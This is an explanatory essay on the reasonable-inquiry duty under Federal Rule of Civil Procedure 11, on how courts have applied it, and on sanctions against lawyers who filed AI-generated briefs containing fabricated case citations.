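# How much checking is reasonable when AI output is cheap to produce and costly to verify

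## The duty to check before filing, and why AI output strains it

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a paper in a US federal court certifies that it rests on an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances. Judges worked out most of what that phrase means when drafting was slow, and a lawyer who had spent three days writing a brief had usually read the cases it cited along the way. Generative AI can draft a brief in seconds, before anyone has read the cases, so somebody then has to check whether the brief is right.

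Suppose a lawyer has until midnight to answer a motion to dismiss her client's case. At eight in the evening she asks an AI system for a draft, and a minute later she has twenty pages that read well, with thirty citations to earlier cases and a sentence on what each court held. If she needs ten minutes to find and read the relevant part of each case, checking all thirty will take five hours, and she has four. She could ask the court for more time or cut whatever she cannot check. She could also check only the cases the argument depends on, trust the rest, and sign. How much must she check before signing?

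### What a signer certifies

Rule 11 covers complaints, motions and briefs. A complaint opens a lawsuit. It must contain short and plain statements of why the court has jurisdiction and why the plaintiff should win, and it must demand some form of relief. A motion asks the court for an order and must give the grounds for the request "with particularity". The rules on pleadings and motions do not define "brief", but in practice a brief is the written argument for or against a motion, and most citations appear there. Discovery is the stage at which the parties must hand over evidence to each other, and the requests and responses they exchange then are covered by separate rules, not by Rule 11.

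At least one lawyer must sign each paper in the lawyer's own name, and a party without a lawyer signs personally. Ordinarily nobody has to swear to the contents, so the signature does the work that an oath might otherwise do. Under the text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2022), the signer certifies four things to the best of the signer's knowledge, information and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

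1. Purpose. The paper "is not being presented for any improper purpose", such as harassing someone, causing needless delay or running up the cost of the case.
2. Law. Every legal contention in the paper, whether a claim or a defence, is "warranted by existing law", or else the signer has a nonfrivolous argument that the court should stretch, change or overturn that law or make new law.
3. Facts. The factual contentions "have evidentiary support". If the signer specifically marks a contention as one still awaiting evidence, it is enough that support will probably turn up after further investigation or discovery.
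4. Denials. Where the signer denies the other side's facts, the denials "are warranted on the evidence" or, if the signer identifies them as such, rest reasonably on belief or a lack of information.

The signer certifies their belief and the inquiry behind it, but does not guarantee that everything in the paper is true. A signer who checked properly and still got something wrong has met the duty.

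An invented case most naturally violates the second item. When Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, he wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Appeals courts have since quoted that line to other lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. But the second item covers contentions, so it fits less well when an AI system cites an invented case for a proposition that many real cases support. Some judges see a gap here and have issued standing orders to fill it. To prevent more such orders, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, proposed a fifth item under which the signer would certify that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited" (Barksdale, 2026, *Rules Suggestion*). The opening words about reasonable inquiry would still apply, so signers would know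 what to check but would not have to answer for a false citation when they had taken reasonable care.

### From good faith to reasonable inquiry

The original rule of the 1930s was less strict. A signer vouched that there was "good ground to support" the pleading, and a court could discipline a lawyer only for a wilful violation. This was in substance a test of good faith, so a lawyer who honestly believed in a filing faced little risk of discipline, even if she had done little to check it.

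In 1983 the Advisory Committee, the group of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts changes to the civil rules, concluded that Rule 11 had not deterred abuses and that lawyers did not know what conduct courts expected of them. Its rewritten rule required "some prefiling inquiry into both the facts and the law" that was reasonable under the circumstances. The committee described this standard as more stringent than good faith and expected more conduct to violate it. It also dropped the requirement of wilfulness and provided that courts "shall impose" a sanction for a violation. The test became objective, so a court compares what the signer did with what a competent person would have done in the same position. Sincere belief in thirty cases she has not opened is therefore no defence for the lawyer with the AI draft. The committee did tell judges to avoid hindsight, to ask what was reasonable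 to believe at the time of filing, and to weigh factors such as the time available.

After ten years of experience with that version, the committee concluded that it needed repair. The 1993 amendments kept the objective standard and sharpened it for legal arguments with the word "nonfrivolous", which the committee chose to rule out what it called the "empty-head pure-heart" excuse. Three other changes are relevant to AI-drafted papers.

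Since 1993, the phrase "later advocating" has meant that a person presents a paper to the court by defending it later as well as by signing or filing it. The committee gave the example of a lawyer who insists on a claim at a pretrial conference, at which point the duty applies again. A lawyer who files a brief on Monday, learns on Tuesday that one of its cases does not exist and defends the brief at a hearing on Wednesday has therefore certified it a second time, now knowing about the error. The duty does not cover statements that a lawyer makes for the first time in oral argument, where there is less time for reflection.

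Another is the safe harbour, which requires a party who wants sanctions to serve the motion on the opponent before filing it in court. The opponent then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the challenged paper, and the motion can go to the judge only if the opponent does neither. Before this change, some lawyers kept doubtful arguments because they feared that dropping them would look like a confession.

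The third change is that courts "may" impose sanctions, where the 1983 version used "shall", and a sanction may go no further than "what suffices to deter repetition of the conduct" by the signer or by others in a similar position. A fine ordinarily goes to the court. The other side can recover its legal fees only if it asked for sanctions by motion and the award is needed for deterrence. The committee suggested that judges consider whether the conduct was wilful or negligent, whether the person has legal training, and what sum would deter someone of that person's means.

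Under Rule 11's safe harbour, a signer who cited invented cases can escape sanctions on an opponent's motion by withdrawing the brief within 21 days of being served, even though the opponent has done the checking that the signer skipped. A judge can still, without a motion, order the signer to explain the conduct, and the safe harbour does not apply to such an order, but the committee expected judges to use that power mainly in situations "akin to a contempt of court". *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes removing the protection for AI-invented authority. Jessica Gunder, another legal scholar whose work Rodriguez discusses, gives the safe harbour as one of her reasons for doubting that Rule 11 is adequate to the problem. However, the safe harbour was meant to get bad papers out of a case quickly and without a fight over sanctions, which is some reason to keep it for fake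 citations.

### Producing a citation and verifying one

Developers train a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and its competitors, on a very large body of text until it can estimate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in any passage. The model writes by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the passage and predicting again.

Legal citations have a rigid form, with two party names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of reports, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on many citations learns this form well. For a famous case, which thousands of documents cite, the most likely continuation is also the correct one. For a narrow point on which few decisions exist, the training text doesn't strongly favour any particular volume and page, but the model still produces a citation in the correct form, with a believable defendant, court and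 year. The prediction step doesn't check the result against a list of real cases, and an invented citation looks just like a genuine one because the same process produced both.

Developers reduce the problem by connecting models to search tools, so that they write from retrieved documents, but errors remain. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites research in which general-purpose models answered case-law questions wrongly in 58 to 82% of queries, while commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers in 17 to 33%. These figures are a poor guide to what a lawyer would get today, because they measure particular tools at single points in time and models have improved since.

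Lawyers and engineers call such inventions hallucinations. The narrower term "fabricated citation" means a reference to a case, quotation or other source that does not exist, including a made-up quotation from a real case. Courts also see errors that are not fabrications in this sense. The hallmarks listed in Rodriguez include citations to overruled cases and to real cases that do not support the point.

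Verification means comparing an output with a source other than the system that produced it. Asking the chatbot whether its cases are real is not verification. When the court challenged the lawyers in *Mata*, they submitted copies of the opinions that ChatGPT had also written. The time verification takes depends on the error. Hicks, writing for Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs free legal databases, explains that a lookup tool will show whether a case exists, but only a careful reading will show whether it supports the argument. The lawyer with the midnight deadline could probably confirm in under an hour that her thirty cases are real, but she needs the five hours to read them. Even then, she may not notice if the draft has left out the one decision that binds the court. Williams calls this an error of omission, as distinct from an error of commission such as an invented case, and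 argues that the only way to find it is to redo the work the tool was supposed to save, because nothing in the output points to what is missing.

The errors that reach judges increasingly seem to be ones that take longer to check. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, as observing that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases". Checking only that the case exists would miss these errors.

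### How many cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the standard count of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. He began it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put his total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The total was 1,455 in mid-May.

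Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts a decision when the court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough, though Charlotin uses his own judgement to include some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed. One entry may cover a single false quotation or, like the entry for *Mata*, ten invented cases. The database covers the whole world but is most complete for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Vaquill, a software vendor, found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October were American. Most involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

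The count is a minimum because it omits fabrications that no one noticed, that a lawyer caught before filing, or that a judge let pass without comment. It also doesn't show the rate of error, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Charlotin himself thinks the count is modest: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, citing the same database, said the problem showed "no sign of abating". The quarterly count has since fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. It is probably real but somewhat smaller than it looks, because he keeps adding older decisions as he finds them. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, and at most 117 of those cases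 can date from the fourth quarter, so the third-quarter figure may still grow. AI drafting has also spread. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share that a detector flagged as containing AI-written text rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Fewer detected fabrications among more AI-written papers would suggest that each paper is now less likely to contain one, at least of the kind that a judge can easily spot.

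Some courts have stopped relying on a flexible standard for citations. In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, posted a rule requiring lawyers and self-represented parties to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that from the start of 2027 the court may respond to a violation by treating the affected issue as waived, striking the document, deciding the appeal against the party who brought it, or imposing a monetary penalty. Under such a rule, the hours of human checking grow with the number of citations, and lack of time doesn't excuse skipping any of it.

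Rule 11 ties the amount of checking to the circumstances, and its drafters had no reason to consider a signer who could produce fifty briefs in a day. Such a signer might argue that there was no time to read them all, and an opponent might answer that the signer could have filed fewer. The question is whether the duty to check changes when output grows but the time available for checking does not.

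## What courts weigh in deciding whether an inquiry was reasonable

When the Advisory Committee wrote the reasonable-inquiry standard into Rule 11 in 1983, it gave judges examples of what to consider: how much time the signer had to investigate, whether the signer had to rely on a client for the facts, whether the paper was based on a plausible view of the law, and whether the signer had depended on another lawyer, such as one who had referred the case. Appeals courts soon expanded this list.

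One of the fullest comes from the Fifth Circuit's *Thomas v. Capital Security Services, Inc.* (1988). Employees had sued a company for race and sex discrimination in hiring, promotion, dismissal and treatment at work. They lost, and the company asked the trial judge to make them and their lawyers pay its legal fees. The judge thought that such sweeping allegations pointed to a lack of inquiry, but called the question close, because the law on how broad the complaint could be was unsettled, and refused. The full appeals court took the case to resolve conflicts among its own earlier decisions on Rule 11. On whether a signer had looked into the facts properly, it wrote, a trial judge may consider:

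- how much time the signer had to investigate;
- how far the lawyer relied on the client for the facts;
- whether it was feasible to investigate before filing;
- whether the lawyer took the case over from another lawyer;
- how complex the facts and the law were;
- how far the facts could come out only through discovery.

For the inquiry into the law, the judge may consider how much time there was to prepare the paper, how plausible its legal view is, how complex the issues are, and whether the signer is a party without a lawyer. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, had given very similar lists a few months earlier in *Brown v. Federation of State Medical Boards* (1987), which also allowed for a good-faith effort to extend or change the law.

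Courts assess a lawyer's inquiry into the facts separately from the inquiry into the law. When a trial judge held a plaintiff's claims legally improper only because they lacked factual support, the Fifth Circuit (2002) treated that as an error of law and reversed the sanctions. The factors for legal inquiry also omit feasibility and discovery, presumably because an opponent can hold evidence but can't withhold case law. This matters for AI drafts because a lawyer can nearly always find out whether a cited decision exists.

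Neither court ranked the factors or gave them weights. None of the lists includes the stakes or the number of papers the signer is producing. However, the Fifth Circuit held in *Thomas* that Rule 11 applies to every paper signed in a case and that each must reflect a reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer who files five motions must make five inquiries. The lists include the time available but don't distinguish between reasons it was short. A judge would have to decide whether a lawyer who has had the file for three weeks and opens it at eight in the evening can rely on a midnight deadline as much as a lawyer hired that afternoon can.

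### Ten listings and an hour of telephone calls

The best-known application of the standard to facts is a dispute over business directories. Business Guides published directories for specialised retail trades and planted small errors in them, called seeds, which a rival would copy along with the rest. In October 1986 the company sued Chromatic Communications Enterprises, a one-man business run from a garage in California. It asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a court can issue before a full hearing, and swore that ten of its seeds had appeared in Chromatic's directory. It filed these statements under seal, so Chromatic could not answer them.

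According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), the trial judge's law clerk asked the company's lawyers, Finley Kumble, three days before the hearing what was wrong with each of the ten listings. The firm asked its client, apparently for the first time, and then withdrew three of the ten. This made the judge suspicious. The clerk spent an hour telephoning the listed businesses and found that nine of the ten listings contained no error.

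The company eventually worked out why. It normally altered listings on purpose and recorded the changes before publication, but for this directory it had compiled the list of seeds after publication. A sales representative compared the printed directory with the questionnaires businesses had sent in and recorded each difference as a seed, assuming the questionnaires were right. But some businesses had misspelled a name or transposed digits on their own forms, and Business Guides' proofreaders had corrected the mistakes. Many of the "seeds" were therefore accurate information that any honest competitor would also have printed.

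If someone at Business Guides had picked one of the ten listings at random before filing and called the number, the call would have had a 9/10 chance of exposing a false accusation, because nine of the listings were correct. Calling two different listings would have been certain to expose one, because only one listing was really false. At the clerk's pace of ten listings an hour, two calls take about twelve minutes. A single call that exposed a false accusation would not have shown how many of the company's other claims were wrong, but nobody could reasonably have sworn to the remaining nine without checking further.

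According to the trial court's first sanctions order, *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 1988), the clerk's first call exposed an error. By the court's account, all seven listings still in dispute were correct, so a call about any of them would have exposed one too.

The tenth listing, a company that Business Guides had invented, did appear in Chromatic's directory. Chromatic produced records showing that someone had ordered its directory from the fictitious company's address and then filled in its questionnaire. Business Guides did not deny planting the entry. The judge treated this as an admission, which left no evidence of copying.

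In deciding on sanctions, the magistrate blamed the company and its lawyers for different things. He faulted Business Guides for the original application but excused Finley Kumble for it, because the client was experienced and had told the firm that the matter was urgent. Once three of the ten seeds had failed, however, he held that both had to investigate the other seven, and neither did. On the morning of the hearing, the company's research director struck out a fourth seed and signed a statement vouching for the rest. On the magistrate's reasoning, an error in one item of a batch means the others need more checking. That inference was sensible here because every seed came from the same list, and a fault in how the list was made was likely to affect many of them.

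In *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 1988), the magistrate and his staff spent more than 130 hours on the sanctions dispute. The trial judge dismissed the lawsuit and ordered Business Guides to pay Chromatic's legal expenses and costs of $13,865.66. Chromatic's owner also claimed about $39,000 in business losses, but the judge thought Rule 11 did not allow him to award them. He emphasized the stakes, though they are on none of the lists of factors, and contrasted the harm to a tiny competitor with the hour of checking that would have prevented it.

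Business Guides argued that it had made the list in 1984 and had no continuing duty to recheck its business records. The judge answered that Rule 11 governed how the company brought lawsuits, not how it prepared its records. The same reasoning would apply to a brief that an AI system drafted. A lawyer may produce a draft by any method she likes, and her duty to check it begins when she intends to submit it to a court.

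The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court on a narrower point, whether a client who has a lawyer but also signs a paper must meet the same objective standard. The Court held, five to four, that the client must. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, relied on the rule's wording, which then referred to the signature of "an attorney or party". She added that clients often know the facts better than their lawyers do, and that what is reasonable for a client may differ from what is reasonable for a lawyer. Justice Anthony Kennedy argued in dissent that a client who hires a lawyer delegates vouching for the papers. O'Connor's best answer was that if a hurried lawyer may reasonably trust the client, and the client has no duty to be careful, then nobody is responsible for a careless falsehood.

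The 1993 amendments changed the wording on which she relied. The certification now comes from "an attorney or unrepresented party", so a client with a lawyer no longer certifies a paper by signing it. A court can still sanction a party responsible for a violation, and the Court's objective test still applies.

### Weak claims and lucky ones

How much inquiry the duty requires depends partly on how plausible the claim is. A claim that fits settled law and ordinary facts gives a competent lawyer little reason for doubt, so a short inquiry may be enough. A lawyer needs to do more before repeating a claim that is improbable or that the other side has already countered with evidence.

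In the Ninth Circuit case *Townsend v. Holman Consulting Corp.* (1991), the lawyer, Fred Wright, did too little checking. He sued an employee benefit plan for a client who wanted his medical costs paid, and he named the plan's law firm as a defendant for its supposed part in the plan's decisions. The firm filed sworn statements that it had played no part in them. Wright produced nothing to rebut the statements, deleted one allegation and kept the firm in the case. The trial judge fined him $3,000 for persisting. Wright argued that his complaint also contained good claims against other people, but the full appeals court held that good claims do not protect a bad one in the same filing.

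The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, used the case to define a frivolous filing as one that is "both baseless and made without a reasonable and competent inquiry". In practice the two requirements are linked, because the less support a claim has, the more checking a signer must have done to justify filing it. The court later used the phrase "sliding scale" for a different trade-off in *In re Marsch* (1994), a bankruptcy case, where it held that strong proof that a paper was frivolous could make up for weaker proof of an improper purpose, and vice versa.

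Because the definition has two halves, a lawyer who checks nothing but turns out to be right avoids sanctions. The Ninth Circuit reached that result in *In re Keegan Management Co., Securities Litigation* (1996). Keegan, which sold weight-loss programmes, offered shares to the public in December 1989. The price later collapsed amid reports that rapid weight loss could cause gallstones. Two lawyers sued on behalf of shareholders, alleging that Keegan had concealed the danger and had either known of it or been reckless in not knowing. The trial judge imposed $100,000 in sanctions on the lawyers and their firms because they had only been guessing when they filed. They later found an August 1989 study that suggested the link. The judge accepted that this study and their other later evidence would have justified the lawsuit, but he refused to count any of it because they did not have it when they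 filed.

The appeals court reversed him. It asked what a reasonable lawyer would have known at the time, regardless of what these lawyers actually knew, and concluded that lawyers should not be sanctioned under this part of the rule for a well-founded complaint merely because they investigated it poorly. It feared that punishing sound complaints would do little to deter bad ones and would lead to more disputes over sanctions. Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain dissented, quoting a 1994 opinion from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, that "a shot in the dark is a sanctionable event" even when the claim turns out to be sound. The Seventh Circuit took a similar view to the Third's, while the First, Second and Eleventh agreed with the Ninth.

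This split matters for AI drafts that nobody has read. If the lawyer with the midnight deadline files her thirty citations without opening any of them and all prove accurate, a court could punish her under Rule 11 on the Third Circuit's reasoning but not on the Ninth Circuit's. The Third Circuit's approach better fits the purpose of a duty to check, because a signer decides how much to check before knowing whether the draft is right. The Ninth Circuit's is easier to administer. Courts seldom have reason to investigate an accurate paper, so the difference is probably smaller in practice than it looks.

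### When a check is costly or the opponent holds the evidence

Feasibility is hard to judge in patent lawsuits, because the proof that a product infringes a patent is often inside the product. In *Judin v. United States* (1997), an inventor watched bar-code scanners in use at a post office and decided that they infringed his patent. Neither he nor his lawyer asked the Postal Service or the manufacturer for a scanner to examine before suing. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, held that they had violated Rule 11 by not trying to get a closer look, even though the attempt might have failed. It also held that the trial court should not have excused them.

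In *Q-Pharma v. Andrew Jergens* (2004), by contrast, the Federal Circuit upheld a trial judge's refusal to impose sanctions. Q-Pharma held a patent on treating damaged skin with coenzyme Q10. Jergens sold a lotion that listed the substance on its label, and it advertised the ingredient's benefits. Q-Pharma obtained the lotion and compared the label and advertising with its patent, but it did not have the lotion analysed in a laboratory. During the lawsuit it learned that the lotion contained only a trace of the substance, and it dropped the case. The court reasoned that the lawyers had compared the product with the patent and were entitled to give some weight to what Jergens told its customers. The decision is fairly generous, since a laboratory test would have cost little compared with a lawsuit.

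In *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Invamed* (2000), the patent covered a way of making a drug, and the patent holders could not work out from samples how their competitors had made it. They then asked the competitors, who would not tell them, and only after that did they sue. The Federal Circuit again found no violation. Together the three cases suggest that the cost or impossibility of the best check excuses a signer only if they have tried the cheaper ones.

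Signers in this position can also label a contention as still awaiting evidence, as Rule 11(b)(3) allows. A plaintiff might plead, for example, that a manufacturer knew of a defect and state that internal emails will probably supply the evidence. The judge and the opponent can then see which statements the signer has verified and which rest on inference.

Under the 1993 committee note, a signer who uses a label must still make whatever investigation is reasonable at the time, and may not sue people without any factual basis. If the evidence does not turn up after a fair opportunity to look for it, the signer need not formally amend the complaint but must stop pressing the point. Business Guides could hardly have used a label to cover its ten seeds, since it could have checked them by telephone alone.

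The option to file a contention that will probably find support later covers only factual contentions. Rule 11(b)(2), which governs legal contentions, has no equivalent. A lawyer may argue for changing the law, but she may not cite cases she only believes probably exist. This difference is reasonable because discovery can turn up an opponent's emails but not a missing precedent.

Signers who cannot see their opponent's records may still have to justify what they relied on instead. Plaintiffs told the Ninth Circuit (2023) that they had no access to the opposing company's underlying data. They had relied on an expert's reputation and experience, and on the company's failure to dispute the expert's report earlier. The court sent the dispute back with instructions to decide first whether the allegations were, viewed objectively, factually baseless, and then whether the lawyer had made a reasonable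 inquiry in all the circumstances.

### Judging a check after the answer is known

A judge considers sanctions only after something has gone wrong, when the missing check usually looks obvious. To counter this, the 1983 committee warned against hindsight and tied the review to the time of filing. In *Thomas*, the Fifth Circuit compared the review to a snapshot taken at signing, and so rejected the idea that Rule 11 obliges a lawyer to keep re-examining a paper already filed. The 1993 amendments relaxed this limit by also covering "later advocating" a filed paper, but they kept the warning about hindsight.

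This objection also applies to the arithmetic of the *Business Guides* calls. A single call had a nine-in-ten chance of exposing the problem only because nine of the ten listings were correct, and nobody knew that before filing. If the company's list had been as accurate as it believed, ten calls would have confirmed ten genuine seeds, and the hour spent making them would have seemed wasted.

The ruling survives the objection because what the company could have known in October 1986 supports it. The company had departed from its normal method when it made the list, and nobody had checked the questionnaires behind it. It was also about to accuse a competitor in sealed papers that the competitor could not answer, and it could check the accusation by telephone. A careful person with those facts, and no idea how the calls would turn out, would probably have made at least a few.

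The same test guards against judging AI users too harshly or too leniently. What a lawyer knew about a tool's reliability when she signed is relevant, as are the warnings that were public by then. An invented case discovered months later does not prove that she was careless, but she does need to explain what she did to check it. A long run of accurate drafts does not show that she checked any of them.

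### The complaint that the standard is too vague

Lawyers have complained since the 1980s that "reasonable under the circumstances" doesn't tell them what to do. The best early evidence for this is Saul Kassin's *An Empirical Study of Rule 11 Sanctions* (1985), which the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts, published two years after the standard took effect. Kassin gave each of 292 federal trial judges a summary of one of ten cases, adapted from published opinions, and asked whether the lawyers had violated Rule 11 and whether the judge would make them pay the other side's fees.

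Judges who read the same summary often disagreed about whether a violation had occurred and whether it was wilful. Up to 48% would have awarded fees. Many relied on wilfulness or bad faith, the subjective tests that the 1983 amendments had just replaced. Judges who had often imposed sanctions in their own courtrooms were significantly tougher on the hypothetical cases, which suggests the outcome depended partly on the judge. Most assumed their colleagues would rule as they had, so they may not have noticed how much they disagreed.

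The study probably overstates how much judges disagree about ordinary filings. Its summaries came from disputes serious enough to produce a published opinion on sanctions, and the judges had had little time to get used to the new rule. They also did not hear from the lawyers, as they would in a real case. But sixteen years after the amendment, Levine (1999) still found inconsistent rulings on what counts as frivolous.

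Courts have largely conceded that their rulings are inconsistent, but they defend the discretion that makes them so. The Fifth Circuit in *Thomas* admitted that rulings had been uneven and had confused judges and lawyers. It still decided that appeals courts should defer to the trial judge, who knows the case and the lawyers and has a better sense of acceptable practice. It thought closer supervision would not make rulings uniform, because many sanctions disputes are close calls that depend on their facts. It expected some conduct to become a clear violation as decisions accumulated.

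It also pointed out that the penalty need not be severe when a signer's inquiry narrowly falls short. The judge should choose the least severe sanction that will serve the purpose, which might be no more than "a warm friendly discussion on the record". Since 1993, judges have not been required to impose any sanction.

This is a good defence of leaving trial judges some latitude, but it gives less help to a signer who has to decide tonight how much to check. The vagueness matters more for some checks than for others. The lawyer with the midnight deadline could probably confirm that her thirty cases exist in under an hour, about as long as the clerk spent on the telephone, and none of the listed factors would do much to excuse skipping that check. Whether she must also read all thirty, or only the ones that carry the argument, depends on the plausibility of the points, the complexity of the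 law and the reason she has so little time. Two careful judges could disagree about that, and she has to sign without knowing which view her judge would take.

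## When a signer may rely on another person or a tool

Few signers gather everything in a court paper themselves. Clients supply the facts, colleagues draft sections, experts explain the science, and databases supply the text of earlier decisions. Relying on a source means accepting what it supplies without checking it independently. The lawyer with the midnight deadline relies on her AI system for every citation she doesn't look up before signing.

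Rule 11 does not forbid a partner from asking an associate to draft a brief. But if the partner signs the brief and one of its cases turns out not to exist, the partner cannot shift responsibility for the violation to the associate. Courts call the signer's duty non-delegable, which means the signer may get help with it but remains personally responsible.

The leading decision is *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). According to *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (2024), a post on the blog Kleefeld on Comics, the Supreme Court reversed $50,000 in sanctions against the signing lawyer's firm because the rule at that time authorised a penalty only on "the person who signed it". Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a lawyer who signs represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment". Two years later, the Court's official summary of *Business Guides* described the signer's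 duty as a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". The 1993 amendments made firms share responsibility for violations by their partners, associates and employees, except in unusual circumstances, but did not reduce the signer's own responsibility.

Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, which can include asking a trustworthy source, even if the source turns out to be wrong. Calling the signer's duty "non-delegable" doesn't mean the signer guarantees everyone else's work. Courts tend to look at whether the signer could have checked with little effort and whether there were warning signs. It also matters whether the source would have been held accountable for a mistake, since that is one reason to trust it.

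### A client's account of the facts

Courts are most lenient when a signer relies on a client. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, considered such reliance in *Hadges v. Yonkers Racing Corp* (1995). George Hadges, a harness-racing driver, was trying to reopen a lawsuit he had lost against a racetrack that had banned him. He swore that he was in his fifth year out of work because the tracks had secretly agreed to keep him out. His lawyer, William Kunstler, signed a memorandum stating that Hadges had not worked for more than four years. The racetrack then produced records showing that he had raced twelve times at another New York track in 1991 and 1993, most recently less than a month before his sworn statement. Hadges had also submitted an undated document as proof of a 1989 incident, but it was from 1987.

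The trial judge fined Hadges $2,000 and censured Kunstler, who had "made no attempt to verify" what his client told him. The appeals court reversed both penalties. It held that a lawyer may rely on a client's factual statements when they are objectively reasonable, and Kunstler had some evidence for each of the false ones. He had his client's sworn account and a former lawyer's statement that Hadges had written to other tracks for permission to race. He also knew from another lawsuit that a New Jersey track had barred Hadges because of the Yonkers ban. The racetrack held most of the proof that the document was from 1987.

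*Hadges* gives weaker support for trusting clients than it might seem to. The racetrack had ignored the new 21-day safe harbour, which was enough on its own to justify reversal, and the appeals court thought the trial judge's remarks read like a personal attack on Kunstler. Asking Hadges whether he had driven in any race at all since the ban might also have exposed the error. He later explained that he had thought the races insignificant because he earned less than $100 from them. Later, in *Goldman v. Barrett* (reproduced on FindLaw), the same court upheld a finding against a lawyer who had based allegations on his clients' insinuations about their opponent. The court explained that a client's word is not enough when believing it would be objectively unreasonable.

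In *Ellis v. Beemiller Inc*, a case in the Western District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer's client had injured his hand while shooting a pistol and blamed a defect in the gun. The lawyer interviewed his clients, collected the police report, medical records and a witness's statement, and looked at the pistol. But he sued the manufacturer without having an expert examine the pistol, which he had held for about two years. The manufacturer's consultant had inspected it twice, and the second inspection found no damage inside the gun where the bullet had supposedly come out. The judge granted the manufacturer's motion for sanctions.

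The Western District of Pennsylvania quoted a 1987 Seventh Circuit opinion, under which the amount of investigation needed depends on the time available and the probability that looking further "will turn up important evidence". Two years was ample time, and an expert's inspection of the pistol was very likely to be informative. The judge contrasted this with the case of a lawyer who relies on witnesses to a road accident, because nobody can repeat the accident.

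### Another lawyer's work

The accident example comes from *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare* (1994). Lawyers in that case signed a shareholder complaint copied from another lawyer's, relying on his research instead of doing their own. The Third Circuit upheld sanctions against them, in the opinion that contains the "shot in the dark" line. A judge takes a second signature to mean that a second person has looked into the claim, and in *Garr* no second person had. That justifies a decision that may seem harsh, given that the other lawyer was a professional who answered for his own complaint.

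Judges weigh whether a signer had to depend on another lawyer, and *Garr* allowed for emergencies. If a client first comes to a lawyer the day before the deadline for suing, the lawyer may file after a less thorough inquiry than would normally be required.

Courts have applied the same reasoning to lawyers who sign a colleague's AI-assisted brief. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a motion in Wyoming federal court cited eight nonexistent cases. Mondaq's *Signature Sanctions*, an article in the legal trade press, reports that the judge fined the lead lawyer $3,000 and two other signers $1,000 each, although those two had taken no part in the work. One of them ran a separate firm. The judge held that "blind reliance on another attorney" can breach Rule 11.

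In a Kansas patent case, five lawyers signed a brief that none of them had checked. Supreme Today's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11 Sanctions for Generative AI Misuse*, a summary on a legal research site, describes the order that Judge Julie Robinson issued in the case, *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock.com*, in February 2026. One of the lawyers, Sandeep Seth, had used ChatGPT to find case law. The brief contained eleven defective references, including invented cases and made-up quotations from real ones, which the opponent found.

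| Signer | Part in the filings | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth, co-counsel | Used ChatGPT for case law and did not check it | $5,000 fine, loss of permission to appear in the case, self-report to disciplinary authorities |
| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer | Signed without reviewing the papers | $3,000 fine, new checking procedures at his firm |
| Kenneth Kula, senior lawyer | Worked on a separate response while on holiday abroad | $3,000 fine |
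| David Cooper, local counsel | Read the briefs on filing day but did not check citations | $1,000 fine |
| Michael Doell, junior associate | Drafted sound sections and made small edits to Seth's | Public admonition only |

Each of the others had some reason to trust Seth, a patent lawyer with more than thirty years' experience who risked losing his licence. He insisted that he had meant to check the citations but was caring for two dying relatives. Joe's firm prohibited AI in court filings, but that policy did not catch an error by a lawyer outside the firm, and it may have made the firm's own lawyers less watchful.

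Judge Robinson criticised the group's "collective failure to devise a system of checking their filings", which suggests that the five did not each have to read every case. If one lawyer had checked the citations and told the others what had been done, a signer who asked about the checking would have had a basis for relying on it. Relying on a colleague with any less than that would probably be blind reliance.

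Cooper's role as local counsel was to vouch for out-of-state lawyers. Federal courts often require such lawyers to work with one admitted locally, and the Kansas court's rules require the local lawyer to participate meaningfully. Cooper had caught a citation error in an earlier filing, which was a reason to check the next one more closely.

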